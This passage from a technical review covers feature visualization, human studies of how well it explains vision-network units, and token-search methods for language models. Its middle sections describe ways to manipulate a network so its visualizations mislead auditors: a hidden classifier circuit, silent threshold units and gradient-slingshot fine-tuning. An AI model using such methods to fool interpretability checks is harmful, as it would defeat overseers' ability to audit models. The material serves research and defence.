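Using photographs as test images may give reference photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right. But participants can choose correctly without knowing what a channel detects. If all the reference photographs show birds, a participant can pick the bird and be correct whether the channel detects feathers, beaks or blue sky. Optimized images are supposed to separate causes from things that merely accompany them, but the task doesn't measure whether they do.

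### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that requires participants to know which part of an image matters to a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the picture. They made two versions, one with the square placed where it left the activation highest and one with it placed where it left the activation lowest. Participants had to choose the version that would still activate the channel strongly. If the photograph shows a bird, for example, recognizing the bird doesn't help, because both versions show the same one.

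Four groups of 50 crowdworkers each saw a different kind of reference: optimized images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. A fifth group of 50 saw no references. Zimmermann and colleagues also scored fixed rules that ignore the channel, such as choosing the version in which the square hides less of the main object.

A simple model of guessing makes the results of both tasks comparable. If participants know the answer in a fraction $k$ of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2a - 1$.

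| Task | Reference images | Accuracy | Share known, $2a-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs | none | about 50% | about 0% |
| Two photographs | optimized | 82% | 64% |
| Two photographs | dataset examples | 92% | 84% |
| Two occlusions | none | 60% | 20% |
| Two occlusions | optimized | 67% | 34% |
| Two occlusions | any other kind | 66–67% | 32–34% |
| Two occlusions | best fixed rules, no person | 63% | 26% |

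Every kind of reference image helped a little, and optimized images helped no more than the others. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that optimized images are better at revealing causes.

The experiment is weaker evidence that optimized images explain units badly, because the task may not be sensitive enough to tell. The blurred photographs nearly show which patch is relevant, yet they gave no advantage either. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and beat the crowdworkers by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so the task would probably miss a modest difference between explanations. The experiment also covered only 18 channels, and accuracy tended to be higher where the two squares differed more in their effect.

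### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the two-photograph task and extended it to nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. For each network, they tested 84 units and recruited crowdworkers until 63 had passed quality checks. They collected more than 130,000 responses and analyzed the 76,000 that passed.

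With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 percent for every network, and no higher for the newer networks than for InceptionV1. Accuracy was lower with optimized images in every network where the researchers compared the two. They left vision transformers out of this comparison because they found no way of making the images that they could justify. The gap was smaller for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which fits the view that noise-like patterns are part of the problem.

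For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the search until the optimized images activated the unit at least as strongly as the strongest photograph in the dataset. People still predicted the unit's responses less well with these images than with photographs.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's range, and a similar point at the low end, instead of from the extremes. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the explanations were optimized images, and it also dropped sharply when they were photographs. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do, so the optimized images stopped being useful only a small step towards the unit's ordinary behaviour. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak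 at the top, so there was no sign that the units were doing something different at these slightly lower levels.

Participants also rated their confidence. With photographs, confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks. With optimized images this was true for at most two, so people apparently couldn't tell which optimized images they had understood.

### The six-unit fooling circuit

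Experiments with people can't establish whether the images help so little because of how people read them or because of how the network processes them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied the network's processing in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that a unit's visualization can have nothing to do with its response to photographs.

They built a circuit of six units and attached it to InceptionV1. Unit $F$ detects feathers and unit $D$ detects donuts, and both already exist in the network. Unit $E$ is a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by a search. Three further units combine these outputs, using a large constant $k$:

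$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

With $k = 100$ and some invented activations, the circuit works as follows:

| Input | $D$ | $F$ | $E$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Image during a search | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

On photographs, $A$ copies the feather unit. During a search, $C$ stays at zero and passes back no gradient, so each step makes the image more like a donut. A visualization of $A$ will therefore show a donut, although $A$ does not respond to donuts in any photograph. The only condition on $k$ is that it be at least as large as any activation of $D$ or $F$.

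The classifier can easily tell search images from photographs because a search starts from noise and never comes near a realistic photograph. It was right on 99.49 percent of new images. Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit showed the visualization of a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. The researchers could also replace $D$ with a filter containing a picture of their choice. When they used the Mona Lisa, the search produced a distorted version of it.

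### Silent units

Their other construction needs no classifier, because it makes use of the large gap in activation between optimized images and photographs. In one layer of ResNet-50, they added a term to each unit's output $y$, which in simplified form is

$$\bar{y} = y + \max(0,\; u - t)$$

Here $u$ is the response of an extra filter, which combines the unit's own filter with a strong, unrelated pattern. The threshold $t$ is higher than any value of $u$ that photographs produce, so the added term is zero on photographs. A search pushes the activation beyond this natural range, where the added term is no longer zero, and from then on it mostly optimizes for the planted pattern. All 512 units in the layer gave nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

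Stopping the search within the natural range might avoid this problem. But when Borowski and colleagues did this, the images were close to meaningless, so this fix could remove most of the method's value.

Both constructions require access to the model. Geirhos and colleagues say that such tampering may rarely be plausible, and they present it mainly as a proof of concept. Someone who trusts the people who trained a network has little reason to fear a hidden circuit. An outside auditor has more reason, because a company that wants to hide what a unit detects has access to the model.

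### Changing a visualization by fine-tuning

An auditor could still easily expose such circuits by checking the architecture for added parts, as Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) point out in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. They describe an attack that adds no parts and only fine-tunes the existing weights.

The attack reshapes the unit's activation in the region that a search crosses on its way from random noise to a target image $q_t$. Within that region, the activation becomes

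$$f(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|q_t - q\|^2$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The gradient is $\gamma(q_t - q)$, which points straight at the target. After a step of size $\eta$, the remaining distance is $1 - \eta\gamma$ times what it was before. If $\eta\gamma = 0.1$, about half a percent of the distance remains after 50 steps. Photographs lie outside the region, and a second term in the fine-tuning loss keeps the activations on them close to their original values.

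The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also had some success against searches with random transformations. In small networks, the search reproduced the target image almost perfectly. In ResNet-50, the resulting image had a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of a tennis ball, but not their arrangement. The manipulation worked better in networks with more parameters, so larger networks may be more vulnerable. Bareeva and colleagues also propose a simple defence that recovers what the unit detects.

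Someone who controls a network's weights can defeat the natural safeguard of comparing optimized images with dataset examples. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) introduces an attack that changes both kinds of visualization at once. If the fine-tuning in such an attack preserves only the network's accuracy, it may also change what the unit detects, and then the new visualization could be correct. Bareeva and colleagues raise this doubt about earlier work, and the second term in their loss is meant to address it.

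### Processing paths in an unmodified network

In the fooling circuit, photographs and optimized images take different routes to the same unit. Most networks have not been tampered with, so the more important question is whether something similar happens in them. Geirhos and colleagues looked for such a difference in the original InceptionV1, using output units because the class each one stands for is known.

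They picked ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each. Then they recorded the activations throughout the network and compared pairs of images layer by layer, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure is 1 if two images rank a layer's activations in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Let $s_{\text{opt}}$ be the average correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$ the average between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes. The score for a layer is

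$$\frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means that an optimized image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does.

The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since an optimized image may well have unusual edges and colours. But a useful picture of a cat should include the parts of a cat, and the score was still low in layers that, according to *Feature Visualization*, respond to parts of objects.

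Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why optimized images score badly. To test this, the researchers recalculated both baselines with two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled each other far more than optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

The layout of the images may partly explain the low correlation. The comparison treats each position in a layer separately, so the largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions). Objects in photographs tend to be near the centre, whereas optimized images often repeat an object across the whole picture. This difference would lower the correlation even if the images contained the same features. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much layout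 matters.

The experiment also covers only one network, one way of making images and output units, so the result for hidden units could differ. Even a high score wouldn't show that an image explains its unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the check and still mislead people about what the unit detects.

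### What the highest point of a function reveals

Better images might score higher on such tests, so Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone could infer from even a perfect visualization.

The theorem treats a unit as a function $f$ that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes that the search succeeds completely and supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activations. A person then applies some rule to predict $f(x)$ for other images. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations always works to some extent, because the error is never more than half the difference between them.

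The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, another unit has exactly the same visualization, but the rule is wrong about it by at least half of the activation range for some image. This holds even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation only ever rises (or only ever falls) as pixel values increase. A companion theorem shows that no rule can reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

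The idea behind the proof fits into two small functions of a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\; 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - 2x)$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualizations can be identical. But at $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so any single prediction for that point is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function needs only one ReLU, so training could produce either.

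Still, the theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't establish how often real units mislead people, and it is compatible with the 82 percent accuracy in the first human experiment. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how likely training is to produce misleading units. The argument also applies to dataset examples, because a few photographs with high activations don't determine the rest of the function either, so it can't explain why photographs helped people more.

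Knowing more about the unit can restore prediction. The four-pixel unit from the previous section is linear, and its best strip of length $\rho$ points in the direction of its weights. Someone who knows that it is linear can recover the weights exactly:

$$w = \frac{f(x^{*})}{\rho^2}\,x^{*}$$

With $\rho = 2$, $x^{*} = (1.26, -0.63, 1.26, -0.63)$ and $f(x^{*}) = 6.32$, this gives $(2, -1, 2, -1)$. The response to the uniform strip $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ must then be 2, which is correct. The striped image and its activation fully describe this unit, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the image's appearance that the unit detects stripes.

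If linearity helps, people should find units that are closer to linear easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units from the 2023 human study. They started searches from photographs and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps had higher human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The evidence is preliminary, because how far the whole search deviated from a straight line showed no relation to those scores.

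### Hypotheses and repairs

Optimized images are still useful, as Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly. They advise using the images to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion, and combining them with other methods such as dataset examples.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) uses optimized images for exploration. It studies concept activation vectors, which are directions in activation space that researchers fit to a concept such as "boat". The paper compares directions fitted by classification with directions fitted by segmentation, which marks the part of an image that an object occupies. Optimized images for the segmentation-based directions had less water around the boats, fewer roads around the cars and less grass around the horses. This suggests that the classification-based directions partly detect backgrounds. Photographs of boats on dry land could test that hypothesis without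 relying on anyone's interpretation of the optimized images.

Other researchers have tried to fix the images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For an output unit, the references are random images of its class; for a hidden unit, they are the patches that activate it most.

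The method compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 5, 1 and 2 at four positions in the generated image, and the sorted reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. Each activation's target is the reference value of the same rank, so the targets are 0, 3, 0 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference, here $(0 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5$. The method doesn't specify where a feature should appear, but it penalizes an image that repeats the feature more often than photographs do. For hidden units, it also weights each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, to keep out things like the grass behind an animal's ear.

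The VITAL images are much easier to recognize. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, identified the class of 67 percent of the VITAL images made for ResNet-50, compared with 69 percent of real photographs and 13 percent of images made with MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave. ResNet-50 itself correctly classified 99.9 percent of its VITAL images and 29 percent of its MACO images.

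In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images as closer to the class name or to the reference patches, and described them more accurately in their own words. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL also did best in a further study, which followed the version of the occlusion task that Fel and colleagues had used to test MACO on 191 people.

However, VITAL is partly designed to make images that resemble photographs of the class and produce similar activations in the layers it matches. A high score on the path comparison would therefore mean less for VITAL than for a method that never used the references. The references can also bring back the problem that constructed inputs were meant to solve. If every photograph that activates a feather unit also shows sky, the generated image will probably show sky too, unless the relevance estimate correctly removes it.

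## Discrete tokens and continuous relaxations

Activation maximization reliably finds images that produce very high activations, though researchers dispute what those images reveal. With text, the search often fails to find such inputs, because a language model accepts only tokens and gradient ascent produces vectors that usually match no token.

### What breaks in text

Tokens are harder to optimize than pixels because they are much further apart. Image files are also discrete, since they store each colour value as one of 256 levels. But rounding an optimized image to these levels moves each value by at most 0.2 percent of its range, which rarely matters. No token lies halfway between "green" and "red", and the real token nearest to an optimized vector may point in an almost unrelated direction.

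Trying every prompt is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts of 12 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{12} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{56}$$

A computer that tested a billion prompts per second would need about $8 \times 10^{39}$ years. But testing every token at a single position takes only 50,000 runs of the model, so researchers can check what a search missed there.

For longer prompts, a search needs a way to identify promising tokens. The gradient is a good guide only if tokens with similar embeddings produce similar activations, which is not guaranteed. The gradient describes how the activation changes very close to the current embedding, and a replacement token's embedding may be far outside that region.

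A model with one-dimensional embeddings shows how this goes wrong. It has three tokens, with embeddings at 0, 1 and 3, and a unit with the activation

$$f(x) = \max\left(12x(1-x),\; 2 - 4(x-3)^2\right)$$

The unit has no ReLU, so its activation can be negative. Tokens 0 and 1 each give an activation of 0, and token 3 gives 2. The activation is 3 at $x = 0.5$, where there is no token. Gradient ascent from any starting point below about 1.44 stops at 0.5. Tokens 0 and 1 are equally close to that point, and snapping to either one reduces the activation from 3 to 0. From these starting points, the search never reaches token 3, which has the highest activation of the three tokens.

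An embedding of 0.5 gives the highest activation over all real numbers, so a better optimizer would not help. Nothing in training pushed the activation down there, because no text produces an embedding of 0.5. The stripes that most activated the four-pixel unit had the same cause. A reader can at least look at the stripes, but can't interpret an embedding of 0.5 until it is converted to a token.

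### Optimizing embeddings directly

The simplest approach is to optimize the prompt's embeddings by gradient ascent on the activation, as image methods do with pixels, and then replace each optimized vector with the nearest token's embedding. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this on a small network in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest word (an angle of 76 degrees).

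In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues measured how much the final replacement lowers activation. They studied BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018, and chose 924 units at random across its 12 layers. The input was a single word between BERT's two fixed markers for the start and end of a text. For that word, they optimized a vector with one entry for each of the 30,522 items in the vocabulary, and let the entries take any value instead of requiring a one-hot vector. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix can give practically any embedding.

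Baeumel and colleagues optimized input embeddings to activate units in BERT. After 5,000 steps without a regularizer, the embeddings produced an average activation of 42.5. When they ran every word in the vocabulary through BERT, the best word for each unit produced an average activation of only 1.28. The optimized embeddings were 1.29 times as long as those of the best words, so length does not explain the 33-fold difference in activation.

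The average cosine similarity between an optimized embedding and the nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit" in BERT's embedding space. If the 30,522 embeddings were independent random directions in 768 dimensions, another random direction would have a similarity of about 0.15 to the nearest of them. Real embeddings are not independent, but the nearest word evidently provides very little information about the optimized vector. For 99.7 percent of the units, another word activated the unit more than the nearest word did.

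Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words are not faithful interpretations of single neurons, because even the best word produces only about 3 percent of the activation a neuron can reach. That conclusion seems too strong. In ordinary use, BERT receives only tokens, so an activation of 42.5 is not part of the neuron's normal behaviour. A neuron that reached 1.3 on one word and stayed near zero on all others would be a good word detector. The researchers themselves say that their vectors may be adversarial inputs.

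They maximized coordinates of the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside the layer. Given the rotation argument, there was little reason to expect any one of these coordinates to stand for a word.

Groups of units gave better results. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues selected the units that the word activated most, relative to each unit's highest activation on any word, and optimized a vector to maximize the group's average activation. The word nearest to the optimized vector was never the original word with 10 units per group, but it was in 67 percent of cases with 250. The vector for "hilltop", for example, was closest to "hilltop", followed by "rooftop" and "horizon".

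The test is somewhat circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because they used the word to choose the units. Still, the search started from random values, and only the choice of group linked it to the word. A group's average activation is also the activation of a direction, so the experiment suggests that embedding search can work for some directions even though it fails for single coordinates.

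### Keeping the search near real tokens

One repair is to penalize distance from the nearest token. For the one-dimensional unit, we can subtract $\lambda$ times the squared distance. The false peak then moves from 0.5 towards token 0 (there is a mirror image near token 1), and its position and height become

$$x = \frac{6}{12 + \lambda}, \qquad \frac{36}{12 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 12$, the peak is at 0.25 and has a height of 1.5. The penalty is zero at token 3, which keeps its activation of 2 and is now the highest point overall. But a search that starts near token 0 still stops at 0.25 instead of reaching token 3, and snapping to token 0 still gives an activation of 0.

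Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) combined regularization with explicit steps that keep the embeddings close to real tokens. They searched for prompts that make GPT-2 likely to continue with a chosen word. They ran the search for one word from many random starts and counted the tokens in the resulting prompts to see which associations recurred. The method targets an output whose meaning is known in advance, so it is closer to the early work on image classes than to the study of hidden units.

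They also found a problem with snapping to the nearest token. They sorted GPT's token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The same few strange tokens kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", and they rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to. Many were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

High-dimensional geometry can explain this. Suppose that 100 embeddings all lie at a distance of 1 from the overall average, in mutually perpendicular directions. Their mean is then 0.1 from the overall average, but 0.995 from each of the 100 embeddings. A token at the overall average would be about ten times closer to the mean than any of the 100 tokens. An optimized vector that blends many tokens may therefore snap to a token unrelated to any of them.

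Another repair projects the vector onto a real token after every step:

$$x \leftarrow \text{Proj}\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)$$

The search then ends every step on a token, but it can get stuck. At token 0 in the example, the slope is 12. With a step size of 0.03, the search moves to 0.36 and the projection returns it to 0, and the same happens at every later step.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, point out this stagnation and propose a method called PEZ. It keeps a continuous vector $z$ throughout, computes the gradient at the real token nearest to $z$, and applies that gradient to $z$:

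$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x = \text{Proj}(z)}$$

Small steps can now add up. With the same step size, $z$ moves from 0 to 0.36 and then to 0.72, where the nearest token is 1. The slope at token 1 is −12, so $z$ returns to 0.36 and then keeps alternating between 0.36 and 0.72. PEZ is no longer stuck at one token, but it never finds token 3. With a step size of 0.2, the first step reaches 2.4, which is nearest to token 3, and the search stays there because the slope is zero. A high activation between tokens never counts as success in PEZ, but the method still relies on slopes that describe the activation only near each token.

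Wen and colleagues did not test PEZ on hidden units. One of their tests searched for prompts that help GPT-2 Large to classify the sentiment of a text:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed template only | 80.8% |
| Projection at every step, two methods | 87.6% and 88.3% |
| PEZ, with and without a fluency penalty | 88.1% |
| Continuous vectors, never turned into tokens | 93.4% |

On this task, PEZ had no clear advantage over projecting at every step. On a task that sorted news articles by topic, it was better by about 2 percentage points. Continuous vectors scored well above all the prompts made of real tokens, so restricting these searches to text lowered the score by about 5 points in the sentiment test. The prompts were often hard to interpret, although some for news articles contained relevant words such as "BBC".

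### Softmax and Gumbel-softmax relaxations

A continuous relaxation limits the search in another way, by allowing only weighted mixtures of tokens. At each position, every token $v$ in the vocabulary has a score $s_v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(s_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s_u/\tau)}, \qquad x = \sum_v p_v e_v$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and the mixture $x$ goes into the model in place of a single token's embedding. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the entries of $x$ are bounded, unlike those in the BERT experiment. The search adjusts the scores by gradient ascent, then picks the token with the highest score at each position.

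The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At low temperatures, the weights are close to a one-hot vector. A typical search therefore starts at a high temperature to explore mixtures, then gradually lowers it until one token dominates at each position.

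Mixtures can still exploit the space between tokens. In the one-dimensional model, equal weights on tokens 0 and 1 give $x = 0.5$ and an activation of 3. The search can also discard the best token early. Its gradient with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_v} = \frac{p_v}{\tau}\left(g_v - \sum_u p_u g_u\right), \qquad g_v = e_v \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

A token's score rises if $g_v$ is higher than the average for the current mixture. If all three scores start equal and the temperature is 1, the mixture is at $x = 4/3$, where the slope is −20. The values of $g_v$ are 0, −20 and −60, with an average of −26.7, so the gradients for the three scores are 8.9, 2.2 and −11.1. The first step lowers the score of token 3, the best token, and raises the scores of the other two. As the temperature falls, the search ends at token 0 or 1 with an activation of 0.

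A discarded token also has difficulty coming back. Its gradient contains its own weight $p_v$ as a factor, so when the weight is close to zero, the score hardly changes. (Adam partly compensates for this by evening out the step sizes.)

The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to the scores at every step:

$$\tilde{p}_v = \frac{\exp((s_v + \epsilon_v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp((s_u + \epsilon_u)/\tau)}, \qquad \epsilon_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$$

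where each $u_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This choice of noise has a useful property: the token with the highest noisy score is a random draw from the softmax distribution at temperature 1. To see why, note that $-\ln u_v$ is distributed like the waiting time for an event that occurs on average once per unit of time. Dividing it by $e^{s_v}$ gives the waiting time for an event with rate $e^{s_v}$, and the noisy score is minus the logarithm of the result:

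$$s_v + \epsilon_v = -\ln\left(\frac{-\ln u_v}{e^{s_v}}\right)$$

The event that happens first therefore has the highest noisy score. Among independent events of this kind, the chance that each one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the second token has the highest noisy score 24 percent of the time. For example, random numbers of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 give noisy scores of 1.81, 3.25 and 0.37. At a temperature of 1, the tokens then have weights of 0.18, 0.77 and 0.04. At a temperature of 0.25, the second token's weight is 0.997. As the temperature approaches zero, each step uses a single token drawn from the distribution. *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics* (2025) also describes this limit.

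The noise changes what the search maximizes. Plain softmax maximizes the activation of the average embedding, $f\left(\sum_v p_v e_v\right)$, while Gumbel-softmax at low temperatures comes close to maximizing the average activation of real tokens, $\sum_v p_v f(e_v)$. For an equal mixture of tokens 0 and 1, the activation of the average is 3, but the average activation is 0. The average activation can't exceed the highest activation of any single token, so the maximum now lies at a real token, token 3 in the example. The same argument holds for longer prompts if the search draws the token at each position independently.

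However, a low temperature makes the gradient hard to use. The weights barely respond to the scores unless two tokens are nearly tied, and then they change abruptly. At a high temperature the gradient is smoother, but the unit is responding to mixtures of tokens that never occur in text. The temperature schedule has to balance these problems. For example, multiplying the temperature by 0.99 at each step lowers it from 1 to 0.25 in 138 steps. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses the same relaxation to learn discrete programs and reports that lowering the temperature too quickly severely harmed the results. Even a slow schedule may miss the best token, because that token can lose its weight while the temperature is still high.

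### Five methods compared on Imaginet

Poerner and colleagues tested relaxations on Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 photo captions. It converts each word to an embedding of 1,024 numbers and passes the embeddings to two recurrent networks, which read the caption one word at a time and update a running vector after each. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes.

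The researchers looked for phrases that maximize 160 randomly selected units in the output layer. In the language half of the network, each such unit is the score of one word, so its meaning is known in advance. They compared five methods:

| Method | What the search adjusts | How it chooses the words |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | nothing | most activating phrase in a corpus |
| Embedding optimization | embeddings | nearest word to each vector |
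| Word optimization | unrestricted weights on the vocabulary | largest weight |
| Softmax | scores behind positive weights that sum to 1 | highest score |
| Gumbel-softmax | the same scores, with noise and a falling temperature | highest score |

They also studied the hidden layers of the two recurrent networks, where the tanh function keeps every activation between −1 and 1. A search can easily push a single unit close to the limit, so to make the task harder, they grouped units whose activations rose and fell together in the corpus and maximized the average of each group.

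Only Gumbel-softmax produced phrases with higher activations than those found by searching the corpus. Embedding optimization, unrestricted word optimization and plain softmax all produced phrases with lower activations. Gradient ascent in a continuous space was therefore not enough by itself to outperform corpus search, even in a small network.

The researchers compared Gumbel-softmax with corpus search in paired t-tests, which divide the average difference between two methods by its standard error. Every difference was significant ($p < 0.001$), with t values of 23.5 for the output layer of the visual half, 33.6 for that of the language half, and 14.1 and 21.7 for the two hidden layers. (The paper gives them as negative numbers because it subtracts the Gumbel-softmax result from the corpus result.) If a test covered 160 units, a t value of 23.5 means that the average gain from Gumbel-softmax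 was about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the gains, so the advantage must have been fairly consistent across units.

The gains were modest. In the seven examples that Poerner and colleagues print, the optimized phrase activated the unit 16 to 43 percent more than the corpus phrase did. That is far less than the gap between optimized images and photographs, or between continuous vectors and real words in BERT. Restricting the result to real tokens thus seems to act as a regularizer, limiting how far the search can push a unit beyond its usual range. But the optimized text is still unnatural. For one visual unit, the best corpus phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", and the optimized phrase was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas".

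One example suggests that optimized phrases can add information to corpus search. For the unit that scores "race" as the next word, corpus search found "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. Gumbel-softmax found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32. (The misspellings come from Imaginet's vocabulary.) The optimized phrase indicates that the unit responds to both horse racing and motorcycle racing, while the corpus phrase mentions only horses. But the comparison uses only the most activating corpus phrase, and the top twenty might well have included one about motorcycles.

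Poerner and colleagues also found that the optimized phrases for visual units rarely contained function words such as "a" and "under", and inferred that the visual half ignores them. Corpus search could not have shown this, because nearly every caption contains function words whether or not they matter. Phrases optimized for the language half sometimes had function words just before the predicted word, as in "campbell lawn raincoat under an" for "umbrella". This supports their view that the language half had learned some syntax.

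The inference about the visual half is slightly too strong. The search has only five positions to fill, so it will leave out a function word whenever a content word raises the activation more, even if the function word has some effect. Deleting the function words from real captions and measuring the change in activation would test their effect directly.

### Unreliable runs on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the unit most, which should have made it easy to match or exceed the corpus activations. Some runs did so, including one in which the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish. For other units, the search ended with a lower activation than it started with, and the researchers could not predict which runs would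 succeed.

The search worked more often when it could change only one word rather than the whole sentence, but it still sometimes failed. When it could also change BERT's start and end markers, it failed completely. The article describes individual cases and gives no overall success rate, so the method's reliability is hard to judge.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers looked at one-word searches, where they could test every word in the vocabulary. In one case, "hands" activated the unit most strongly, but the relaxation gave it a very low weight while the temperature was still falling, and that weight could not recover. Only the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles" remained at the end, and none of them activated the unit strongly. The one-dimensional search loses token 3 in much the same way.

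In a second case, a unit responded strongly to "for", but none of the tokens with the closest embeddings were among the thirty that activated the unit most. During a search, reaching one of these neighbours gives no sign that a much better token is nearby. Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that some units are so specialized that gradient ascent has little chance of finding the right token.

It is unclear why the method worked on Imaginet but not reliably on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler point to BERT's greater complexity, but the studies also differed in other ways. Poerner and colleagues maximized outputs and groups of hidden units in a network trained only on captions, whereas Bäuerle and Wexler mostly maximized single neurons inside a 12-layer model. Training pushed each word score to respond to at least some phrases, but it may not have done the same for an arbitrary hidden neuron.

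### Reconstructing an input instead of maximizing a unit

Bäuerle and Wexler had more success with a related task, especially for early layers. They ran a sentence through BERT, saved the activations of an entire layer and searched for an input that reproduced them, starting from a random sentence of the same length. In some layers, the search replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". It recovered some other words at every layer, but replaced "for", "and" and commas with seemingly random words at relatively early layers.

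This success shows that the relaxation can find real tokens in a transformer, but the task differs from maximizing a unit in two ways. First, a whole layer supplies hundreds of target numbers for every position, while a unit supplies one number to increase. Second, the original sentence reproduces the saved activations exactly, so at least one solution consists of real tokens. When a search maximizes a unit, the highest point may lie between tokens, as in the one-dimensional example.

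Even plain embedding search can work with a target this rich. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so they could search one position at a time. They optimized a continuous vector until it reproduced the hidden state, then tested tokens from nearest to farthest until one reproduced it too.

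Testing up to 2,000 candidates after 1,000 optimization steps recovered 66.9 percent of prompts exactly, and testing 10,000 candidates after 2,000 steps recovered 97.5 percent. Part of that success comes from brute force, since 10,000 tokens is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. Some vectors converged but still led to the wrong token, most often when the right one was a common function word whose embedding was close to many others.

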